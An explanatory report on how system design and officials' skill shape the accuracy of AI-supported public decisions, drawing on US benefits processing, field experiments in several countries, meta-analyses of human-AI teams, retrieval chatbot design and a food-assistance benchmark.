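# How system design and officials' skill determine the quality of AI-supported government decisions

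## What an AI-supported public decision is, and what makes it a good one

Public bodies make very large numbers of decisions about people, such as who receives a disability benefit, which family a social worker visits and which tax return an inspector opens. In an AI-supported decision, an official receives a score, summary, answer, recommendation or draft from software called an AI decision-support system, and remains responsible for what the public body then does. These officials include caseworkers, benefit examiners, adjudicators and judges. In full automation, the output takes effect without anyone acting on it first. Agencies often run both kinds of system side by side.

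The quality of an AI-supported public decision depends on both the software and the official using it. The official needs to receive the output in a form they can understand, know enough to notice when it is wrong, and have time to check it.

### How much governments use it

Each year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, collects an inventory of AI uses from US federal agencies. The 2025 edition, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) compares this with 1,757 for 2024, a rise of 105%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of a little over 2,100. On either count, some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and according to FedScoop's *Disclosed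 government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, its spokeswoman said the agency had mostly changed what it reports. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, about half, as in service or on trial.

The inventory also leaves out a lot of AI use. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report many ready-made commercial products in bulk instead of one by one. Much everyday chatbot use is probably reported in bulk this way. FedScoop quoted an OMB deputy director as saying that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. An earlier audit, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), found that uses of generative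 AI (systems that produce text or images) rose from 32 to 282 in one year at 11 agencies.

Agencies label 445 of their AI uses "high-impact", the category most relevant to decisions about people, and 215 of these are at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The label brings extra safeguards, but it applies only where AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. That test fits decision support badly, because if an official reads a score and then signs, the agency can always argue that the official was the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Brookings found that agencies had moved 32 uses out of the riskier category between 2024 and 2025, more than half of them on "principal basis" grounds. Of the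 high-impact uses already in service, over 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

These numbers don't measure how many decisions are made. The Social Security Administration lists just 17 uses that support service delivery and benefits processing, but it receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year.

### One claim, from application to appeal

Suppose a warehouse worker with a damaged spine can no longer work and applies for Social Security disability benefits. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) describes the steps in processing such a claim and the software used along the way.

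After the worker applies, a Social Security field office reviews the application and sends it to a state office, where a disability examiner makes the first decision. Predictive AI models can select some applications for accelerated review before the examiner opens the file. This affects how long the worker waits, but the examiner still decides whether the worker is entitled to benefits.

Next, the examiner reviews the case file, which can include more than 1,000 pages of medical records. About 80% of them have no fixed format, and one study estimated that half of the evidence repeats reports from earlier visits. Some state examiners use a program called IMAGEN, which searches these records and puts what looks like the key medical evidence first. The examiner then has to apply the rules. Staff can ask an internal chatbot about policy, and it answers in ordinary language with a link to the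 policy document behind the answer, as the agency's chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, explained in MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*.

The examiner decides, and the worker receives a letter. If the claim is denied, the worker can ask the state office to reconsider and then appeal to an administrative law judge, who holds a hearing. At this stage, adjudicators can use a program called Insight, which analyses the text of a disability decision. According to the Social Security Administration (2024), it alerts them to possible quality problems that they can fix before the case moves on. Reviewers at the Appeals Council, the next level up, also use it. El Cronista reports that since October 2026 judges have been able to issue some fully favourable decisions as a single, shorter notice that gives the outcome, the date the disability began and the reason for the finding. A claimant who wants the detailed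 reasoning can request a separate worksheet.

So AI can be used at five or six points in this one claim, and each time an official receives something different. In 2025 the agency also named writing decisions as a possible future use of generative AI.

### Kinds of system

The way software works strongly affects what an official can check. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems by what each type lets people inspect, and its distinctions fit the tools officials encounter.

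**Fixed rules.** Programmers write the rules of a benefit into code, and the official receives a result showing whether the applicant is eligible and for how much. Several US states run their benefits this way. Anyone with access can read the rules and trace a result to the line that produced it, so in principle these systems are the easiest to check. In practice, thousands of rules interact, and a rule that looks harmless can hurt people when it is applied. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses applicants who have been out of work for more than six months, and so refuses women on maternity leave. People disagree about whether to call such systems AI.

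A **risk score** is a number that tells an official how likely an outcome is, calculated by a statistical model that has learned from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a method that gives each fact in the record a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability. Auditors can read those weights. They can't do this with more complex models, so they have to run test cases and examine the outputs. Amazon scrapped a system for screening job applicants because it had learned from ten years of résumés to mark down mentions of women's colleges, and no single rule caused this. Even with a readable model, an official deciding one family's case can check only the facts that went into the score, not the score against the outcome, which hasn't happened yet.

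**LLM assistants.** A large language model (LLM) learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it, and public bodies use it to summarise files, answer questions and draft letters. The output is fluent, but how easily an official can check it depends on the task. An answer with links takes a minute to verify. Social Security's chatbot gets its links through retrieval, in which the software first fetches passages from the agency's own policy documents and the model then answers from them. The official can compare a draft letter with the file. A summary is harder to check because she has to read the original to find out what it leaves out. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, the explanation is not guaranteed to reflect how the model produced the answer. They cite New York City's MyCity chatbot as a cautionary case. It served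 business owners, not officials, and wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

**Agents.** An agent is usually an LLM with access to other software, so it can carry out several steps by itself, such as looking up a record, requesting a document and filling in a form. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, to work this way. To check an agent's result, an official needs a record of the steps that led to it. Peltier thinks agents are ready for government work if agencies test them constantly, because they can "do things that you may not expect". Rystrøm and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that no existing evaluation accurately measures what agents can do in administrative tasks.

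### Five tests of a good decision

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw listed accuracy, fairness and timeliness in the title of a 1973 article on welfare claims. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to US food assistance, still cites that article. Accuracy can be split into getting the facts right and applying the law correctly, and fairness into equal treatment and proper reasons. Together with timeliness, these make five tests for a public decision, with or without AI.

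A good decision must rest on *correct facts* about the person it concerns. An interviewee told WFDD (2026), a US public radio station, about an automated decision that linked a veteran's death to his military service on the grounds that he had service-connected hypertension. The death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, which is a different disease.

*Correct application of the law.* An examiner can have every fact right and still apply the wrong rule, or last year's version of it.

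A good decision treats like cases alike. Social Security's judges have had grant rates ranging from 10% to 90%, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance. Their caseloads may differ somewhat, but with a range that wide, the same claim would probably have succeeded before some judges and failed before others. Fixed rules are more consistent, but they also repeat any mistake in every case it affects.

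A good decision gives reasons that the affected person can contest. People can challenge a refusal only if they know what it was based on. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) observes that in California's food assistance programme, the decision notice is often the only visible account of how the agency applied its rules.

A good decision is timely, because even a correct decision can come too late to help. Social Security had 911,000 initial disability claims waiting at the end of September 2026, and an initial decision took 185 days on average, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000*.

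A system can pass one of these tests and fail another on the same cases. The VA Office of Inspector General (2026) reviewed about 8,100 decisions on benefits for veterans' survivors, all made by a fixed-rule system that extracts data from scanned documents. In most cases the evidence supported the grant. The inspectors found legal errors in at least 2% of the decisions, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. But at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had some legal or procedural deficiency, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence or a missing finding in the family's favour. Someone who measured only whether the right families got the money might have scored the system as high as 98%, even though it failed the test of giving reasons in almost every case.

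Doing better on one test can also mean doing worse on another. An examiner who reads all 1,000 of the warehouse worker's pages is more likely to get the facts right, but everyone behind the worker in the queue waits longer. One extra hour of reading on each of 2.2 million claims would take about 1,200 people a year of full-time work. A tool that finds the right pages would ease this conflict between correct facts and timeliness, which is much of its appeal. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that VA officials credit automated tools with helping them process a record 3 million claims in fiscal 2025. Whether the gain in speed reduces accuracy depends on what officials do when the tool finds the wrong pages.

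### Relying on the system too much or too little

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong. For example, the system's summary of the worker's file might leave out the scan that proves the spinal damage, leading the examiner to refuse the claim. Under-reliance means rejecting the system when it is right, as when the summary points to the scan but the examiner, who has seen bad summaries before, disregards the summary and refuses the claim.

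Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the evidence warrants. It is only one cause of over-reliance. An examiner who knows the software's limits may still follow its advice because she has forty more files to get through that day.

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must act before the system's output takes effect. Some laws require one. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that a VA technology chief told a congressional hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Representative Nikki Budzinski replied that the loss of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 makes that promise harder to keep. They were talking about different things, because a human is in the loop whenever someone has to press the button, even if that person looks at nothing first.

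The accuracy of a system therefore does not determine the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. Imagine three examiners using the same software to decide 100 claims, where the only choice is to grant or refuse and the software recommends the right outcome in 90. The first follows every recommendation and gets 90 right. The second overrules 20 recommendations, 15 of which were correct, and gets 80 right. The third overrules 10, two of which were correct, and gets 96 right. Joint accuracy, the share of cases that official and system together get right, depends on whether the recommendations the official overrules are the wrong ones, which a test of the software alone cannot measure.

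The gap is even wider for summaries, because a summary contains no decision to score. Every sentence in it can be true even if the summary omits the one page that would have settled the claim.

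## Choosing which decisions to support with AI

An agency considering AI for some type of decision can leave the decision to its officials, let the software decide, or have officials decide after seeing the software's output. Trials in government show that the last option isn't always the most accurate, though it looks safest because it keeps a person responsible and seems to combine the strengths of officials and software.

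### Official alone, AI alone or both together

Two experiments with Senegal's tax administration had opposite results. In one, inspectors chose half of the annual tax audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion and that the administration was 17 percentage points less likely to carry them out. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues), another version of the same study, puts the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the inspectors did much better in both versions.

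The other experiment concerned property tax in Dakar, where officials have to estimate what each property would rent for with almost no reliable price records. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, to have their properties valued either by officials using their own judgment or by an algorithm using satellite images and features that officials recorded on site. Certified assessors also valued 2,289 properties as a benchmark. The gap between the tax value and the benchmark was 45% smaller with the algorithm than with officials' judgment. It was 56% smaller with a version of the algorithm that used only remotely collected data, because some of the features officials had entered were wrong.

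When officials valued properties themselves, they also failed to treat like cases alike, and similar properties got very different tax bills. Owners of the most expensive fifth of properties paid an effective rate of 1.7%, while owners of the cheapest fifth paid 3.8%. Corruption doesn't seem to explain the gap, since officials undervalued expensive homes just as much when they valued them from photographs and had nothing to gain.

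Knebelmann and colleagues point to the data available for each algorithm to explain why theirs beat the valuers while the audit algorithm lost to the inspectors. Theirs was trained on 4,916 professional valuations. The audit algorithm's designers had no record of who had evaded tax, so they relied on international best practice. The audit algorithm was also competing with highly skilled inspectors.

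In a Colorado child-protection trial, Grimon and Mills (2025) estimated in *Better Together?* that social workers who could see a risk score did better than either the workers or the score would have done alone.

In other places the combination has not improved decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a recommendation based on risk scores in a random half of the cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the share of the judge's decisions that matched it from 69.9% to 75.5%, but did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the recommendation automatically would probably have been worse than leaving the judge to decide alone, mostly because it called for cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre,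 2026) reviewed the wider research on courts and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Joint accuracy and break-even accuracy

A simple formula helps to explain why results vary so much. Call the AI's accuracy *p*, the share of cases in which its recommendation is right. Then:

**joint accuracy = *p* × (official's accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (official's accuracy when the AI is wrong)**

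The examiner in the previous section overruled ten of 100 recommendations, and eight of those ten were wrong. The software was right in 90 cases, and she decided 88 of those correctly (97.8%). It was wrong in ten, and she decided eight of those correctly (80%). Her joint accuracy is 0.9 × 97.8% + 0.1 × 80% = 96%. Buying a better model raises *p*, the software's accuracy. The official's accuracy when the software is right and when it is wrong depends on her skill, how the software presents its output and how much time the job allows for checking.

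Break-even accuracy is the value of *p* at which officials do exactly as well with the AI as without it. Setting joint accuracy equal to the officials' unaided accuracy and solving for *p* gives:

**break-even accuracy = (unaided accuracy − accuracy when the AI is wrong) ÷ (accuracy when the AI is right − accuracy when the AI is wrong)**

If the AI is less accurate than this threshold, the agency would get better decisions by switching it off. To calculate the threshold, an agency has to know how officials respond to right and wrong advice on the same kind of case. It can rarely learn this from ordinary use, because nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. It can learn this from an experiment that deliberately shows people both.

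### The Los Angeles caseworker experiment

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran such an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for public benefits, including food assistance, and had about four years' experience on average. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that government eligibility workers commonly make. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer is yes for an older client on Social Security and no for a working-age client without a disability.

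A control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose these suggestions in advance from LLM outputs. They had a correct suggestion for every question and a plausible wrong one for 35 of them, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) and 100%.

Even the least accurate chatbots helped caseworkers on average, and more accurate ones helped much more. The control group got 49% of the questions right. Caseworkers whose chatbots were 53–73% accurate got 57% right, compared with 73% for those whose chatbots were 80–93% accurate and 76% for those whose chatbots were 96–100% accurate.

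However, the caseworkers' gains flattened as the chatbot improved. From the lowest range to the middle one, the chatbot's average accuracy rose by about 24 percentage points and the caseworkers' by 16. From the middle range to the top one, the chatbot's rose by another 11 points and the caseworkers' by only 3. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The middle range had only 17 caseworkers, so it is hard to tell whether the gains level off or just rise more slowly than the chatbot's accuracy throughout. Either way, caseworkers whose chatbot was right every time still missed about a third of the hard questions, though they could have got them all right by copying its answers.

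The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. They spent a median of 37 seconds on each question with a suggestion, about the same as the control group's 38 seconds.

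Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe the benefit as an average improvement of 40% in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a summary published by the chatbot's developer, Nava. This is presumably a relative figure, since the average gain across all the chatbots was 21 percentage points on a base of 49%. A manager could easily misread it as 40 percentage points.

### How accurate the chatbot had to be

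Gosciak and colleagues report how caseworkers did with a right suggestion and with a wrong one on the 35 questions that had both. The last column below applies the break-even formula to their figures.

| Questions | Unaided | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
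| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

On easy questions, a correct chatbot suggestion raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by 45. The chatbot therefore had to be right more than four times for every time it was wrong to avoid lowering accuracy overall. On hard questions, a correct suggestion added 45 points and a wrong one took away 9, so one correct suggestion made up for almost five wrong ones.

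The 17% shouldn't be used as a quality standard. Each question had four or five possible answers, so guessing would get 20–25% right, and the control group did no better than that on hard questions, at 22.4%. Bad advice can't do much to lower the accuracy of people who are guessing. The 81% matters more in practice. Nava's real chatbot got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 76% when the researchers asked the same questions in free text, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. It may well do better than that on easy questions, but if it didn't, it would make caseworkers less accurate on questions they already knew how to answer.

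These break-even figures are rough. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, and the researchers sorted questions into easy and hard by the control group's scores, which in some cases came from as few as eight people. A question that eight people happened to do well on counts as easy, and its unaided score is then partly luck, which exaggerates the contrast between easy and hard questions. If the true unaided scores were 68% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, the break-even figures would be 69% and 31%. The figure for easy questions would still be higher, but the gap would be much smaller.

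The test also differed from real work. The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, and the suggestions had no links to the policy behind them. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestions they could find, so these probably misled people more than a typical chatbot error would. But because the test was multiple choice, caseworkers didn't have to write a good question or make sense of a rambling reply.

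These caseworkers advise clients but do not decide who is eligible. Eligibility workers have more training in food assistance and cover fewer programmes, so they would probably score higher without the chatbot. If they reacted to suggestions as these caseworkers did, the chatbot would have to be more accurate to help them.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

An AI that clears the break-even point makes officials more accurate, but officials using it can still be less accurate than the AI alone. They do better than the AI only if the wrong recommendations they correct outnumber the right ones they reject.

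Suppose the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and an official wrongly rejects 5% of its correct recommendations. This adds 4.5 errors on average, so she has to correct 4.5 of the AI's ten errors to be as accurate as the AI alone. If the AI is right in 98 cases, the same rejection rate adds 4.9 errors, so she would be less accurate than the AI even if she corrected both of its errors.

Caseworkers using a chatbot can even do worse than either would alone. Suppose a chatbot answered 75% of the easy questions in Los Angeles correctly, the same share as unaided caseworkers. If caseworkers reacted to its answers as shown in the table, they would get 71.5% right.

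*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the standard evidence on this question. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). This loss was slightly larger for decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). When people created content such as text or images, the same comparison showed a small gain from combining them with AI, but it could have been due to chance.

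The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The pair did better than either alone when people were more accurate (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews by themselves and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. At identifying birds, they were 81% accurate by themselves and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the results, but the experiments did not test it directly.

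Most of these experiments predate the wide use of LLMs, and their participants were often crowdworkers or students. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. They again found that people with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The margins of error for this shortfall and the earlier one overlap, so the gap hasn't clearly grown, but it has persisted with better models.

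The update also has weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results come from experiments that tested the AI alone, and the comparison that matters here depends on those. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Both reviews average over studies that differ enormously, so neither can be used to predict how a particular benefits office will do.

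There are exceptions to the average. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions alongside AI systems, the teams got 81.7% right. People alone got just over a third right, and the best AI on each team, chosen separately for each question, got about three quarters. The participants improved the results even though they were much less accurate than the AI. They could compare answers from two AI systems, and disagreement may have warned them when to be careful.

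*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models mathematically when a person stops adding value to an AI's decisions. It assumes that people treat the AI's advice as new evidence even when it comes from facts they have already considered. If the person and the AI have nearly the same information, using the AI alone is best as soon as it is more accurate than the person. If their information overlaps less, the AI must be more accurate by some margin before it is better to leave the person out. This is theory, but it fits the child-protection trial, where workers knew about the current allegation and the score came from past records.

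Where the law requires an official to decide, an agency can't use AI alone, so the useful comparison is between officials with and without AI. Testing the AI by itself is still worthwhile because it shows how much accuracy the agency loses or gains by having a person decide.

### A procedure for choosing

An agency can make the choice in four steps, taking one type of case at a time.

**1. Measuring how well officials do unaided.** The AI has to be more accurate when officials are already good at the decision, so the agency first scores a sample of officials on cases whose correct outcomes experts have already established. Managers shouldn't guess these scores from seniority, as years of experience only weakly predicted them in Los Angeles. The agency should also score easy and hard cases separately, judging difficulty by a separate measure such as expert ratings or an earlier test.

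Some decisions can't be checked against a known correct answer. If a judge sets cash bail, for example, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court without it. An agency can still test whether AI improves such decisions by showing its output to officials in a random selection of cases and comparing the outcomes with those of the remaining cases, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did. This test can't measure how accurate the officials or the AI would be alone.

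**2. The agency should run the AI on the same cases.** A supplier's accuracy figure comes from other cases, often easier ones. The test should also use the AI in the form officials will use, since Nava's chatbot lost nine points just from the switch to free text. The agency can then compare the AI with the unaided officials and check whether they make the same mistakes. If the AI mostly fails where officials are strong, there is a case for combining them. If the AI is far more accurate and officials have no information that it lacks, as with most of the properties in Dakar, a human check may only add errors.

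**3. An agency should find out whether its officials can spot the AI's errors.** Their ability to spot errors determines how accurate they are when the AI is wrong, which was the weak point in Los Angeles. Errors are much easier to spot in an answer that links to its source than in a risk score. Gosciak and colleagues think verbatim policy quotations might help caseworkers catch errors, but their experiment did not test this. Without evidence that its officials can spot errors, an agency should assume they will miss most of them, so the AI has to be accurate enough to be safe with little help from the reviewer.

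**4. The choice should reflect how harmful a wrong decision would be.** The formulas above count every mistake equally, but some do more harm than others. Telling an eligible family that they don't qualify for food assistance may leave them without it for months, while encouraging an ineligible family to apply wastes an afternoon of their time. An AI's mistakes can also be worse than an official's because every office that asks the same question may get the same wrong answer. If each mistake the AI causes does twice as much harm as each mistake it prevents, the break-even figure for the easy questions rises from 81% to 90%. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for questions with serious consequences, such as those about eligibility.

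Whether to use an algorithm can depend on the case, even within a single programme. In Dakar, officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties, which would mean overtaxing owners who may be poor. Officials did especially well when they had met the owner or the property was rented out. If the government wants to avoid overtaxing these owners while keeping valuations accurate overall, Knebelmann and colleagues recommend that officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and the algorithm value the rest.

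An agency can also divide the work within a case, for example by having software find the relevant medical records and an examiner judge what they mean. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The review can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, and few of its studies involved decisions like a benefit examiner's.

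## Building a system whose answers hold up

Dividing the work within a case also helps an agency decide what kind of software to build. To decide the warehouse worker's disability claim, the examiner must establish what is wrong with the worker's spine, apply the rules on who counts as disabled, and use her own judgment where the rules leave room for it, such as how much weight to give a doctor who saw the worker only once. Finding facts, applying rules and using judgment go wrong in different ways, so each needs a different technique.

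### Facts, rules and discretion

For facts, the most useful output is a short extract with a link to the page it came from. Software can search a 1,000-page file for scan results and job dates, and the examiner can check each extract against the linked page. She may then notice, for example, that the software has mistaken pulmonary hypertension for ordinary hypertension. Links don't help her find facts the software missed, so the agency has to measure how often that happens by running the software on files that its staff have already read in full.

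Rules with a definite answer are better suited to fixed-rule software. In an approach called rules as code, an agency produces an official version of its rules that a computer can run. Testers can then check the income limit for food assistance at the exact dollar where eligibility ends. The code can't determine whether a cousin sleeping on the sofa belongs to the household, so someone still has to enter the correct facts.

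LLMs can help write this code. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments with the food assistance and Medicaid (public health insurance) policies of seven US states. LLMs did better when the policy logic was simple and the prompts were detailed, but complex policies still needed human knowledge and review. The experiments began in 2024 and mostly used GPT-4o, so current models probably do better. Having an LLM draft code is safer than having it decide each case, because reviewers can correct a mistake in the code once, before it affects anyone.

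Discretionary decisions have no single correct answer. An LLM assistant can still help by setting out the considerations on each side, with links to the record, and leaving the choice to the official. The evidence for this approach is mostly indirect and comes from what happens when LLMs make the choice themselves. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, showed eight LLMs ten pairs of homeless households and asked which household in each pair should get transitional housing, a scarce and intensive service. When the models saw only predictions of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 nearly always chose the household at higher risk, while the other seven tended to choose the one at lower risk. Both policies are defensible, but an agency that switched models could change its policy without anyone deciding to.

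Asking the LLM to justify its recommendation doesn't fully solve this. In a follow-up study, *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) found that models occasionally chose one household but gave reasons for choosing the other. A list of considerations at least avoids presenting one choice as the answer, but it can omit the most important consideration. Whether such lists lead officials to better decisions is still unknown.

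### How an LLM assistant answers a question about the rules

Officials often just want to know what the manual says, and retrieval is designed for this. For example, a caseworker in California might ask, "Can my client deduct the cost of the bus to her medical appointments?"

1. Before anyone asks a question, developers collect the agency's policy documents and split them into short passages. Software converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
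2. When the caseworker sends her question, the software converts it into numbers in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
3. The software sends the question and these passages to the LLM, with an instruction to answer only from the passages and to say so if they don't contain the answer.
4. The LLM writes an answer and lists the passages it used, and the caseworker sees the answer with links to them.

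Nava, the company behind the chatbot in the Los Angeles experiment, added a safeguard to the last step. According to Nava's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*, the LLM gives only the document and paragraph number for each quotation that appears under its answers, and ordinary software copies the text from the source. This makes an invented quotation very unlikely.

The process can still fail at every step, starting with the documents. When Digital Government Hub collected state manuals, it found that part of California's Medicaid plan was scanned pages that software couldn't search, with some revoked policies crossed out in pen. Software that converts such a page into text could easily treat a crossed-out rule as current. Texas's Medicaid guide left out the sections on income and resources, which were on a separate web page. A developer who loaded only the official guide would have built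 an assistant without those sections.

Sometimes the document isn't public. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of how well LLMs answer clients' questions about food assistance, includes a Missouri client's question about how long unspent benefits stay on a payment card after a case closes. Federal rules let a state remove benefits either 274 days after the client last used the account or 274 days after each payment. Missouri counts from each payment, but the model couldn't find this on the state's website, and the state's policy memos were behind a password. The model told the client it couldn't confirm which rule applied and advised planning for the stricter one. This was probably the best answer without the memos, but an official needs the actual rule.

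The software can also fetch the wrong passage. Nava gives the example of someone in California receiving the Medicaid requirements for Texas. Michigan's manual covers food assistance, Medicaid and a summer food programme in more than 1,200 pages, so a passage about one programme's income limit may look much like a passage about another's. Splitting documents into passages can also lead the software to fetch a rule without the exception in the next paragraph.

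Even with the right passage, the assistant may apply the rule to the wrong facts. The caseworker didn't mention her client's age or disability status, and the answer about the bus fare depends on both, so a good assistant would ask. Vals AI found that models met an average of 28.2% of the grading criteria when they had to answer in one go, 32.7% when they could search the web, 52.7% when they could hold a conversation, and 58.4% when they could do both. Some of the gain from conversation may have come from the simulated client's own follow-up questions, which drew out more detail.

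Finally, a citation can be genuine and still fail to support the answer. The assistant might tell the caseworker that her healthy 40-year-old client can deduct bus fares, and accurately quote a passage about deductions for older and disabled people. Nava's method of copying quotations can't prevent this. Policy staff can measure how often it happens by comparing a sample of answers with the quoted passages, one claim at a time.

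Developers should also record which passage contains the answer to each test question and check whether the software fetched it. If it didn't, they need to fix the documents or the search, and a better LLM is unlikely to help much.

### When the system should pass a case to a person

An assistant abstains when it answers "I don't know." A system can also abstain by estimating its confidence in each answer and passing the least certain cases to an official. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often its answers are right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

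Imagine a system that answers 1,000 questions and gets 850 right. Its developers sort the answers into five equal groups by confidence.

| Group | Average confidence | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Most certain | 99% | 198 |
| Second | 96% | 192 |
| Third | 92% | 184 |
| Fourth | 83% | 166 |
| Least certain | 55% | 110 |

If the system passes the 200 of 1,000 questions it is least certain about to officials, it gets 740 of the other 800 right, so its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 85% to 92.5%. The overall total rises from 850 right answers to 900 if officials get 80% of their 200 right, but falls to 820 if they get only 40% right. Passing these questions on helps only if officials get more than 55% of them right, which is the system's own accuracy on them, and questions that are hard for the system may be hard for officials too.

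Abstention also creates work. Suppose an official takes two minutes to read and accept an answer from the system, and twelve minutes to work one out herself. Reading all 1,000 answers takes about 33 hours. If the system declines to answer a fifth of the questions, officials spend 27 hours reading answers and 40 hours working out the rest, which doubles their workload to 67 hours. That is still far less than the 200 hours they would need without the system, but an agency that had planned for 33 hours would have only half the staff time it needed.

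Calibration alone doesn't make abstention work. A system that reported 85% confidence in every answer and got 850 of 1,000 right would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't show which 150 were wrong. Abstaining on a random fifth would leave its accuracy at about 85%. Another system might rank its answers well but be overconfident, reporting 90% confidence even for the least certain group. Abstaining on the lowest-ranked fifth would still work, but a rule to abstain below 80% confidence might exclude almost no answers. An agency therefore needs to test confidence scores on cases with known answers before using them to route work. It can't rely on an LLM's tone, since the chatbots that Digital Government Hub tested often gave wrong information confidently.

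### How LLMs have done on public-service tasks

The Vals AI benchmark tests how well models answer questions about food assistance rules. It has 459 scenarios covering all 50 US states, Guam and the Virgin Islands, and published scores come from a random 230 of them. One LLM plays the client, the model under test replies, and a third LLM grades the conversation against criteria that food assistance experts have validated. Each scenario has six or seven criteria on average, and a model's score is the share it meets. In the original study, published in June 2026, the best of 12 models scored 68.1%. By 12 October, Claude Opus 5 had reached 76.9%.

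Newer models have therefore improved the result, but even the best one misses almost a quarter of the criteria. The true share may be a little lower, because the grading model tended to be too strict. It agreed with human experts on 80.6% of 124 criteria, and when they disagreed, it was too strict about twice as often as it was too lenient. More importantly, the benchmark tests general-purpose models that use the open web to answer clients' questions. Models did worst when the answer depended on local procedures that states don't publish, and an official's assistant could be given documents that contain those procedures. The benchmark doesn't show how much that would help.

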